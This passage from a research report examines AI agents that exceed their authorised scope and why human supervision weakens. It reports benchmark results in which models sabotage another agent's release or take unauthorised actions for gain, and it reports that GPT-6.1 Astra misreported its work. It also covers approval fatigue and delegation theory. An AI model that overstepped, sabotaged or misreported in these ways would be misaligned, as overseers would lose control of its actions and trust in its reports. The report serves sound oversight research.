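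The models' written reasoning fits this pattern. In 88 per cent of the crossings in this environment, the agent mentioned the reward formula or its standing against the other agent. But the agent that started behind never finished its own release in 1,247 runs. Kanchi's simulations show that it could have finished in time with perfect play, but the models may have treated sabotage and defeat as the only options. GLM-5 also returned no text in about 30 per cent of its calls in two of the groups without a listed action, so its zero results there are weaker evidence.

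Cao and colleagues found high rates partly because their tasks made the unauthorised option visible. Each permitted step returns a detail that makes an unauthorised next step look natural. An agent in a workplace without such prompts might never consider the extra step.

Kanchi also tested models in a simulated queue of security incidents, where two agents need the same limited help. When the option to overstep was listed and its effect stated, Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 each took it in nine of ten runs. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, did not overstep in any of 100 runs across both environments, although doing so would have benefited them. About 88 per cent of their stated reasons concerned harm or fairness, and only 28 per cent concerned whose work it was. Models that hold back mainly to avoid harm might still overstep when they think no one would be harmed. Kanchi warns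 that Opus 5.5 may have recognised the situation as a test.

In a later version of the queue, both agents could finish on time if neither interfered. Sonnet 4.5 acted on the other agent's incident in 27 of 40 runs, and the other agent missed its deadline in 15 of those runs. When a program blocked all such actions, both agents finished in all 40 runs. When Kanchi replaced the program with a model that reviewed each action, one agent still missed its deadline because the other had misused its authority over its own incident. An agent can therefore do harm while staying within its assigned authority.

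### Products that ask before continuing

The product a model runs in also affects how often the model exceeds its authority. Qu and colleagues compared OpenHands, which asks before continuing, with three more permissive products, using the same three models in each. The last column gives the share of tasks each product completed.

| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
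|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |

Sonnet 4.6 was overeager about 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands, though the OpenHands overreach figures leave out runs that timed out. OpenHands still completed slightly more tasks than the other products. Qu and colleagues conclude that the product matters more than the model.

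It is harder to tell whether asking caused the difference, because these products also differ in their instructions and tools. An experiment that turned the questions on and off within one product would better isolate their effect. Qu and colleagues studied the agents with permission checks disabled, so the 27.7 per cent figure does not apply to Claude Code in Manual mode, where a person would see most changes before they happened.

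Zhang and colleagues compared runs within the same products and found that agents exceeded their authority in 14.0 per cent of runs when they consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6 per cent when they did not. Judging from these figures, agents consulted the user in roughly a third of runs. The simulated user replied only when contacted and refused any proposal outside the agent's authority, so these refusals may explain some of the difference. Agents may also have asked more often on tasks where they were already less likely to overstep. An agent that asks about one point can still overstep on another that it did not raise.

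### Where people would ask and the model would act

An agent can misjudge its authority by overreaching or by stopping when it should go ahead. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) measured both mistakes using 156 scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Three computer science students labelled the scenarios, and at least two of them agreed on 149.

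| Model | Acted where most annotators would not | Held back where most annotators would act |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.2% | 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.3% | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 19.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.8% | 25.8% |

Across the ten models, the first kind of disagreement ranged from 20 to 59 per cent and the second from 19 to 29 per cent, so the models differed mainly in how readily they acted. The students split two to one on 70 scenarios, so disagreeing with their majority is not always an error. Rewording the question without changing its meaning shifted how often one model chose to act by as much as 52.5 percentage points.

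Pochampally also wrote pairs of scenarios that were meant to differ in one feature. In one pair, a user either tells the agent to move a meeting or only asks it to check the calendar for conflicts. When the user had not requested the action, the models chose to act 78 to 100 percentage points less often. The students' votes for acting fell less, from 81 to 53 per cent. When an action was made irreversible, the models chose to act 17 to 63 points less often.

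The models were stricter than the students about unrequested actions, which is hard to reconcile with the overreach in the other benchmarks. This may be partly because they were judging someone else's proposal. When Pochampally gave the models 48 of the same scenarios as tasks to carry out with tools, every model asked the user less often than it had when judging. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate of asking fell from 47.5 to 4.2 per cent, although it could always send a question. Several things changed at once, since the models now had to devise the action themselves and the task didn't mention permission. A model that answers cautiously when asked about authority may not consider it while carrying out a task.

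### Misreading, eagerness or a preference for independence

An agent might exceed its authority because it misunderstands its limits, is too eager to finish the task or do it better, or prefers to work without supervision. The logs of a single run are often consistent with all three explanations.

The paired requests in Overeager-Gen are the best test of the first explanation, and they show that unclear limits cause some overreach. DelegationBench also supports this. When a written policy determined the right decision, three models chose correctly between acting and asking 97 to 100 per cent of the time, so they can follow rules about authority when they have them. But unclear limits explain little of what happened in ScopeBench, where the client had stated what was off limits, or in Kanchi's experiment, where each agent had a written assignment.

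Kanchi's experiment is the best test of whether agents overstep to gain something, because it varied the gain and kept the limits fixed. Overstepping rose sharply when the text stated the consequence of crossing a limit, which supports the idea that agents overstep for gain. ScopeBench is also consistent with this idea, since agents could finish only by crossing the limit. The office tasks by Cao and colleagues fit a milder version of it, in which agents gather extra material to do a better job than the task requires, but that study did not vary the agents' reasons for doing so.

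An agent that prefers independence should exceed its authority even when doing so does not help with its task. In Kanchi's experiment, agents that were not competing and saw no stated consequence never interfered with another agent's release. This is weak evidence against such a preference, because interfering would not have freed them from a supervisor. A test for the preference must include an action that reduces supervision without helping the agent finish its task. SysAdmin, described earlier, came closer to this and found little power-seeking. The newer results can be explained without a preference for independence, but none of these benchmarks was designed to detect one.

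The main experiments in these six studies also did not vary how burdensome it was for an agent to ask. They changed the stated limits, the reward, the model, the product or the amount of reasoning. The comparison between OpenHands and the permissive products concerns whether an agent asks, not how burdensome asking is. The studies therefore show that agents often exceed their authority, but not whether burdensome supervision makes them do so more often.

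### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that, in internal tests, the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back and did not always report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

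According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. The Journal's report did not name the evaluations, and the press coverage gives no rate of overreach to compare with the benchmarks.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises before OpenAI released it. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the model completed an unsanctioned attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off, and the model may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation. In some runs it reasoned that an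 action was outside its limits but took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it, so a misread instruction cannot explain those runs.

GPT-6.1 Astra had become less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete, but worse at staying within its permitted scope. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain as saying that it remains difficult to keep an agent in scope while letting it push through obstacles. OpenAI has yet to establish why the model became worse at staying in scope. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI had described a pressure to finish tasks, which is one possible cause.

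## Why supervisors approve more and check less

An AI agent can gain authority by asking permission as its designers intended, without exceeding its current limits or requesting wider limits. Suppose it sends its supervisor dozens of requests a day, nearly all of them harmless. The supervisor refuses very few, and each approval that causes no problems is a reason to read the next request less closely. Eventually the supervisor chooses a setting that approves everything.

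Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The post, published when auto mode was new, says Claude Code users accept 93 per cent of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives 97 per cent. Neither post explains how the company counted the prompts, so the difference may not be a real rise.

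Supervisors who read every request may still approve nearly all of them. If one command in a hundred deserves refusal, a perfect supervisor approves 99 per cent, only one point less than a supervisor who never looks. In its August post, Anthropic contrasts these prompts with plans, the outlines that Claude can submit before it starts work. Users reject 39 per cent of plans, so they read at least some of what Claude sends them. But a plan contains more to disagree with than a single routine command, so users might reject more plans even if they read everything with equal care.

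### From single approvals to standing permission

Users' settings are firmer evidence that authority has widened. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python or JavaScript program, which is almost the same as allowing every command, since such a program can run other commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks.

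*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, sometimes called "YOLO mode", to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. Supervisors who learn little from reading prompts have a sensible reason to stop reading them, even when they are not tired.

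Developers of agents can also widen authority by changing a default. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the mode for people who wanted to start a large task and walk away without having to answer constant requests for approval. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* reported that an administrator at first had to approve its use. From 14 August 2026 it was the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Most of the prompts are therefore gone before new users on these plans have had time to tire of them. A second model still reviews the riskier actions, so auto mode is not the same as approving everything.

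### Anthropic's data on new and experienced users

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) provides the largest body of evidence on how supervision changes with experience. At the time, Claude Code still asked for approval by default. The paper measures work in "turns", which begin when Claude starts working and end when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

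| Measure | New users, or earlier | Experienced users, or later |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | Around 9% |
| Length that one turn in 1,000 exceeds | Under 25 minutes (autumn 2025) | Over 45 minutes (January 2026) |
| Interventions per session by Anthropic's own staff | 5.4 (August 2025) | 3.3 (December 2025) |

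Only the longest turns grew longer, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds. The longest turns grew steadily, without jumps when new models came out, then became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled. Anthropic concludes that its models can handle more autonomy than people give them, and calls the difference a "deployment overhang". That conclusion depends on both what the models can finish and how much harm the extra mistakes would do, and turn lengths don't measure harm.

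Claude also stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. It stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35 per cent of cases, and to get approval or confirmation before acting in only 11 per cent. Most of these stops therefore concerned how to do the work rather than whether Claude had the authority to do it. Anthropic adds that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

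Anthropic interprets the first two rows of the table as a change of strategy. New users approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but unlike approval, stepping in usually takes effect after an action has begun. It works for an edit that the user can undo, but not for an email that Claude has already sent. Only 0.8 per cent of actions on Anthropic's public interface for developers appeared irreversible, though Claude itself made that estimate.

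Users also interrupt Claude for many reasons. The most common, at 32 per cent of interruptions, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17 per cent came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users let more than 90 per cent of turns run without interruption. Anthropic accepts in a footnote that these users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. Its own staff intervened less over time, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

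### Earned trust, fatigue, or different people

The rise in auto-approval could reflect trust that Claude has earned, or people tiring of prompts. It could also appear without anyone changing their habits, if people who use auto-approval are more likely to become heavy users. Anthropic included only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day, which is unusual. Suppose that 100 people sign up, of whom 20 always use auto-approval and 80 never do. If 10 of the 20 and 15 of the 80 reach 750 sessions, the rate of auto-approval is 20 per cent at the start and 40 per cent among the 25 who remain.

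Anthropic also has an interest in the answer. It sells Claude Code, and in its February study it advised governments not to require human approval of every action. Six months later, when it announced the new default, it reported that business customers who used auto mode produced about 25 per cent more pull requests (proposed code changes submitted for review). This doesn't make the figures wrong, but outsiders cannot inspect the underlying sessions, and in many cases Claude did the classifying.

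*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of changing users by following the same 400 reviewers, each of whom had judged at least ten pull requests written by AI agents for public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the first half of a reviewer's record to 36.8 per cent in the second. Comments on the code fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth. Approval of pull requests written by humans in the same projects fell over roughly the same months, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient.

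Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, because a reviewer who had merely come to trust the agents would still inspect their code as thoroughly as before. The decline in comments is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because reviewers often comment when they find a problem, so better code would also produce fewer comments and more approvals. The rise in approvals followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, which counts somewhat against better code as the cause. But the study did not measure code quality directly, and Yu and colleagues accept that if the agents improved, approving more of their work was reasonable.

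Researchers can tell trust from inattention by inserting a request that plainly deserves refusal. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one permission prompt displayed a dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 13.6 per cent refused it, whereas auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Testers caught about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

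The drop from 17 to 5 per cent is consistent with fatigue, although each tester saw only one such prompt, so the early and late figures come from different people. But more than four-fifths of testers missed the danger even before they had seen many prompts, so tiredness within the session cannot be the main cause. They may already have had the habit of clicking "yes", or failed to recognise the danger. They also had little to lose, because they were not working on their own projects.

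That comparison gives little information about careful supervisors. When auto mode was new, Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far, and it missed 17 per cent. Anthropic wrote at the time that for someone who carefully checks every action, auto mode was "arguably a regression". Auto mode can be safer than the average tester but less safe than an attentive expert, and the August post recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

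Evidence from outside the company also suggests that supervisors often approve actions with little checking. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64 per cent often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61 per cent. Even careful code review doesn't make up for unchecked approvals, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code.

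Among developers who knew of security incidents involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. This is the opposite of what we would expect if approval followed from well-informed trust. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long each person had used agents. Developers who gave agents more autonomy did not compensate with closer checks or more safeguards. The survey relied on people's own reports of their habits and can't establish what caused them.

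Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Half of the respondents said both that agents reduced their workload and that at least five of ten supervision activities were very or extremely demanding. For a developer in that position, skipping checks is tempting even without much trust in the agent. The study also found that time pressure was one factor in how closely practitioners checked. The researchers advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since users may approve because they are tired rather than satisfied.

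### An experiment with user-written rules

If frequent prompts wear people down, supervisors might do better by settling most questions in advance, while they are fresh. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as answering email and arranging a trip to the airport. The day's tasks required 11 of these, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

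Some participants decided whether to approve each action. Others had a model that allowed eight actions and referred ten to them, including all seven overreach actions. The rest set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Person decides every action | Model decides some actions | Person writes rules first |
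|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the person was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time spent on permissions, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less than those who decided every action and 14.5 points less than those with the model. The second gap was not statistically reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan added some participants to the rule-writing group late, without random assignment, but the gaps were slightly larger in the original randomised sample.

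The rules protected people poorly because most only required the assistant to ask first. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreach that the assistant asked about. They explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group. None of the required tasks involved reading private information, so a "never" rule would have blocked this kind of overreach without hindering the work, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. Of the 23 who chose "ask", 17 later let the assistant read private messages.

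Fatigue explains little of this. Eighteen actions are few compared with a day's work, and the people who saw the most prompts approved the smallest share of overreaching actions. The 66.8 per cent figure covers only people who had chosen "ask", and they may have been more willing to agree from the start. It is also unclear how many of the approvals were mistakes. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome, and a user who approves such a call gives the assistant authority to make it. Yan's experiment therefore measures how readily people widen an assistant's authority when it proposes something that sounds useful. Participants in all three groups felt in control.

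### Whether using agents erodes the skill to supervise them

Rest can restore a tired supervisor's attention but not lost knowledge. Mitchell and colleagues argue that continued use of agents causes such a loss, or as they put it, "oversight degrades the overseer". A developer who lets an agent write the code gets less practice at weighing evidence, spotting oddities and working through problems, which are the skills needed to check the agent's work. The developer also loses track of how the software fits together. Both losses leave the developer badly prepared to catch the agent's rare and serious mistakes.

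Mitchell and colleagues take the core of this argument from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of automation*. In their account, the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skill and awareness decline, so the operator is least able to take over when doing so matters most.

There is still little direct evidence that people who supervise agents lose skills. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies that link automation and AI use to weaker analytical thinking and reduced vigilance, along with early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Writing an essay is very different from checking an agent's commands. Salerno and colleagues summarise a more relevant study, in which students who used coding agents did better on their initial task but understood the code less well. Poor understanding of one program makes supervision harder,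 though it does not show that anyone lost a skill they once had.

There is better evidence that skill still matters. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and had Claude rate how well each user understood the task. Sessions that ran into trouble still ended in verified success 15 per cent of the time for experts and 4 per cent for novices. Novices abandoned 19 per cent of their troubled sessions, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for everyone else. The ratings are partly circular, because correcting Claude counted as a sign of expertise.

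Across all sessions, most of the benefit came between novice and intermediate level, and experts did only slightly better than intermediates. If supervision follows the same pattern, an expert who gets a little rusty may lose little, but a beginner who relies on agents and never gains a working grasp of the subject would be a much weaker supervisor. Mitchell and colleagues also worry that beginners may never develop the skills needed to check an agent.

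The experienced Claude Code users who interrupt more often seem to contradict the argument, since people losing the ability to supervise might be expected to step in less. Their behaviour suggests that some users adapt, an objection Mitchell and colleagues consider. They reply that a search engine only returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person must authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. But a few months of data can't settle whether the ability to supervise declines slowly. A developer might also get better at noticing when Claude has gone off course while getting worse at the programming needed to fix it. And the interruption rate doesn't measure whether users step in at the right time.

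Researchers could test this directly by planting known errors in an agent's work and checking whether the same people still caught them months later. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planted errors as a routine check on supervisors. They also suggest regular work without AI, rotation between tasks and an end to targets that reward output alone. These measures all take working time, so most supervisors would need their employer's permission to adopt them.

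Poor supervision could also affect the agents themselves. Developers often train models on human feedback, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that if developers count a tired user's quick approval as a success, training may favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Users would then find it even easier to approve without checking. Nobody has yet shown this possible feedback loop in a deployed agent, and it would not depend on any agent wanting more authority.

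## How organisations and competition widen what AI may decide

An employer, a customer, a court or a faster rival usually determines how many AI agents a person must supervise, how soon the work is due and who is liable for a mistake. Since the 1970s, economists working on delegation theory have studied how much an organisation should let a subordinate decide. They use "agent" to mean anyone who acts on another's behalf. They mostly had human employees in mind, so only some of their conclusions apply to AI systems.

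### Discretion within limits

Bengt Holmström set out the basic problem in *On The Theory of Delegation*. An agent knows which decision is best for the supervisor but prefers a somewhat different one. The supervisor cannot check which decision is best and can only limit the options from which the agent chooses. In the standard case, the supervisor does best by letting the agent choose freely within an unbroken range of options.

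Suppose an AI purchasing agent places orders, and the right amount to spend is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £1,000. The agent knows the right amount but always wants to spend £100 more. The supervisor's best rule is a spending cap of £900. This cap limits the agent when the right amount is between £800 and £1,000, which averages £900. If the agent wanted to overspend by £300, the best cap would be £700. If it wanted to overspend by £500, it would have no discretion, because it would spend exactly the cap every time.

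The supervisor could instead keep the decision and ask the agent for advice, but an agent that wants to overspend has a reason to exaggerate. With a bias of £100, it can credibly report only whether the right amount is above or below £300. The supervisor then spends £650 if the report is "above" and £150 if it is "below". The table gives the typical error under each arrangement, measured as a root mean square, which gives large errors extra weight.

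| Arrangement | Agent wants £100 too much | Agent wants £300 too much |
|---|---|---|
| Agent decides freely | £100 | £300 |
| Agent decides under the best cap | £93 | £232 |
| Agent advises, supervisor decides | £176 | £289 |
| Supervisor decides without the agent | £289 | £289 |

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, proved the general result that a supervisor does better to delegate to a better-informed agent than to ask for its advice, provided that their conflict of interest is small relative to the supervisor's uncertainty. In the purchasing example, delegating is better when the bias is below about £289. Foerster and Habermacher describe the choice as one between losing information and losing control.

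Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the supervisor worse off than full delegation, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. An agent that expects a veto proposes what the supervisor will accept, so its proposals reveal less of what it knows. This counts against approval prompts only if the AI agent adjusts its proposals in the same way. If it reports honestly, the supervisor can ask it what it knows, and the main reason left to delegate is to save the time spent asking and reading the answer.

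Later work found exceptions. Ivanov (2010), in *Informational control and organizational design*, showed that Dessein's ranking reverses if the supervisor can restrict how precise the agent's information is. Firms can often restrict software in this way by limiting which files it may read. Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, found that when the number of possible situations is limited and the conflict of interest is moderate, the supervisor does not always gain from an agent whose goals are slightly closer to the supervisor's, and may prefer an amateur to an expert.

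### Formal and real authority

In these models the agent already has the information. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, study the case where the supervisor and the agent must both work to get it. They face several projects that look alike. The supervisor has probability E of learning what the projects are worth, and the agent has probability e. Each can raise their own probability by putting in more effort.

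To the supervisor, their own favourite project is worth B and the agent's favourite is worth αB. The closer α is to 1, the closer the supervisor's and agent's interests are. The agent gets b from its own favourite and βb from the supervisor's. Some projects are so bad that nobody chooses a project without knowing what it is worth.

If the supervisor has formal authority, the expected payoffs before subtracting the burden of effort are:

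- supervisor: EB + (1 − E)eαB;
- agent: Eβb + (1 − E)eb.

A supervisor who knows the projects picks the best one, but one who doesn't will accept whatever an informed agent proposes, because the proposal is still worth αB and a blind choice could be disastrous. The agent therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E)e, the chance that the agent is informed and the supervisor is not.

If the agent has formal authority, the payoffs become:

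- supervisor: eαB + (1 − e)EB;
- agent: eb + (1 − e)Eβb.

For the same E and e, the supervisor gains Ee(1 − α)B by keeping formal authority. The right to decide matters only when both sides know the projects and disagree. Delegation must therefore offer the supervisor some other benefit, and for Aghion and Tirole this is mainly initiative, since people put less effort into finding good projects if a supervisor may overrule them. With E at 0.6 and β at 0.5, the agent's benefit from becoming informed is 0.4b under the supervisor's authority and 0.7b under its own. Delegation encourages the agent to learn more, but the supervisor loses some control.

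Their other answer is that people value freedom at work and will accept lower pay for it. Neither reason obviously applies to an AI agent. An organisation doesn't have to offer software pay or freedom to recruit it, and how hard the agent searches depends on its training and settings, which need not change when a supervisor gains or loses a veto. On this theory, an organisation would keep formal authority over AI agents as long as doing so had no drawbacks.

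### More agents for each supervisor

Real authority can still move to the agents as a firm adds more of them. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the supervisor's total effort stays the same as the number of agents grows, if each agent's probability of knowing the projects doesn't change. Suppose that probability is 0.9, and that a supervisor with one agent learns the projects with probability 0.6. With six agents, the supervisor divides the same effort among them and learns each agent's projects with probability 0.1.

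| | One agent | Six agents |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the supervisor knows each agent's projects | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Each agent's real authority, (1 − E)e | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Expected value of each agent's work | 85.2 | 66.7 |
| Expected value of all the work | 85.2 | 400.2 |
| Value of the right to overrule each agent | 16.2 | 2.7 |

The firm has not changed any rule about what agents may decide. Each agent's work is worth less because the supervisor more often accepts a second-best proposal, but the firm still gains because it has six times as many agents. Human agents would also respond to the lighter supervision by learning more, which would raise their real authority above 0.81.

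The bottom row suggests how a formal change could follow. Suppose that delays from waiting for approval lose the firm 5 per agent. With one agent, the right to overrule is worth 16.2, so the firm keeps the approval step. With six, the supervisor's inattention has already reduced the right's value to 2.7 per agent, so the firm does better to abolish the step.

Aghion and Tirole also show when a firm would stop adding agents. In this example, an unsupervised agent is worth 0.9 × 70 = 63. The firm stops at some number if each agent costs more than this to employ, but the model sets no limit if each costs less. A person's salary may well be more than 63, while running another copy of a program may cost less.

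This conclusion holds only if even an unsupervised agent's favourite project has some value to the firm. A 10 per cent chance of losing 700 in an accident would wipe out the whole 63. A firm that ignores rare accidents will therefore give each supervisor too many agents, and its accounts may look excellent until an accident happens.

Dividing responsibility among several supervisors can also weaken control. Aghion and Tirole consider co-owners who share the profit equally, each of whom benefits if any of them catches a poor proposal. In the one-agent example, if effort becomes steadily more burdensome, a single owner is informed 60 per cent of the time. With two owners, each is informed about 23 per cent of the time and at least one is informed about 41 per cent of the time, so the agent's real authority rises from 0.36 to 0.53. This result can reverse if a modest effort is easy for each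 owner but anything more is very hard.

In theory, some firms overload supervisors on purpose. Aghion and Tirole prove that it is best to hire past the point where another agent is worth the attention it takes, because staff work harder when their supervisor is too busy to interfere. There is no such benefit if the agents do not work harder when left alone. A firm that copies the staffing ratios of a well-run human team could therefore give up control over its AI agents without getting any more initiative from them.

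*Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2017) considers people whose judgment gets worse as they monitor more situations, and concludes that people will hand some decisions to machines even when human input would improve those decisions. Many practitioners in the survey by Salerno and colleagues found supervision demanding, but the survey did not compare people who supervised different numbers of agents, so it cannot show how much real authority shifts with each additional agent.

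### Why a firm may withhold authority from a better AI

Employees' effort is at stake as well as supervisors' attention. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt Aghion and Tirole's model to a firm with both a human employee and an AI system. The AI learns about the projects with probability E at no extra cost, and when it does, it always recommends the one the firm prefers. The employee must make an effort to learn about them and has some private preferences, such as a truck driver's wish to pass through a friend's town.

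If the AI decides, the employee's choice takes effect only when the AI has no information. The better the AI, the less often this happens, so the employee makes less effort. Athey and colleagues call this falling "asleep at the wheel". Unlike approval fatigue, it can happen to an employee who is not tired, because it is sensible to put less effort into work that rarely affects the outcome.

Suppose that the firm's favourite project is worth 100 and the employee's favourite is worth 90 to the firm. The employee values the firm's favourite at 40 per cent of their own. The AI knows the projects 80 per cent of the time. With the paper's simple formula for effort, the results are:

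| Arrangement | Chance that the employee knows the projects | Firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides, employee fills gaps | 20% | 83.6 |
| Employee decides, AI fills gaps | 68% | 86.8 |
| No AI | 100% | 90.0 |
| AI decides, employee's knowledge stays at 68% | 68% | 92.2 |

The AI knows the projects more often than the employee does and never picks the wrong one when it knows. The firm still does better with the employee in charge, because giving the AI the decision would cut the employee's chance of knowing the projects from 68 to 20 per cent. If the employee worked equally hard either way, the firm would choose the AI. These figures are calculated directly from the payoffs, because the condition printed in the paper for this case inverts the ratio of the two efforts and would always favour the AI.

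The firm would do better still with no AI, since the employee would have nothing to fall back on and would learn everything. If the AI had authority, the firm would gain from having it only if it had information about the projects at least about 89 per cent of the time. Athey and colleagues therefore argue that a firm may deliberately choose a less reliable AI, or even a biased one whose recommendations the employee dislikes enough to work harder to avoid them.

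Organisations need to change how they motivate people when AI does parts of their jobs, Athey says in a Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) account of the work. A firm that could reward attention directly, for instance by paying employees for catching planted errors, might get the 92.2 in the last row. The model rules this out by assuming that the employee's effort depends only on private benefits. The result also depends heavily on how much effort falls, which Athey and colleagues assume and do not measure. If the employee's effort barely responds to the AI, or if the employee's goals are very different from the firm's, the firm always gains from a better AI.

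This gives firms a reason to withhold authority from the AI, but only while they need the employee. When the AI's knowledge is nearly perfect, the employee's effort hardly matters, and Athey and colleagues expect the firm to give the AI the decision and eventually to replace the employee.

### Delay, liability, rivals and vendors

Few studies have examined how firms divide decisions between people and AI in practice. In *From Automation to Augmentation*, Espinal Maya (2026) screened 6,096 records of research on human-centred work and reviewed 120 papers. Only 14 had direct evidence on who holds decision authority, compared with 87 on workers' psychological and social conditions. The search targeted one field, so it may have missed studies from others. The logic of the four pressures below is clear, but the evidence for them varies widely in quality.

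An AI agent can gain authority when a different department starts deciding whether it must ask before acting, even with no new evidence about the agent. In the file-deletion example from earlier in the report, asking causes a delay valued at 2 and avoids an expected loss of 5, so an owner who bears both wants the agent to ask. A delivery team that bears all of the delay but only 30 per cent of the loss weighs a benefit of 1.5 against a delay valued at 2, and tells the agent to go ahead without asking. A compliance office that answers for the loss but not for the delay wants the agent to ask every question, even when the delay is valued at 6.

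The best recent evidence comes from Salerno and colleagues, who found that time pressure affects how closely practitioners check. They did not establish who in the firm had set the deadlines.

Aghion and Tirole report a common legal view that a superior with the power to intervene should be liable for harm caused by a subordinate who cannot pay for it. An AI agent cannot pay, so the loss falls on its user, the employer, the vendor or the victim. In the file example, the employer wants the agent to ask only if the employer bears more than 40 per cent of the loss. A contract that reduces the employer's share below that level gives it a reason to remove the question.

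Aghion and Tirole also describe growing support for adjusting liability to real authority, so that directors and parent companies are liable for more if they oversee fewer activities. This seems fair to an overloaded supervisor who could not have known what an agent was doing, but it would let a firm reduce its liability by giving each supervisor more agents, which weakens control. Holding the firm liable for the full loss, however many agents each supervisor has, would avoid this.

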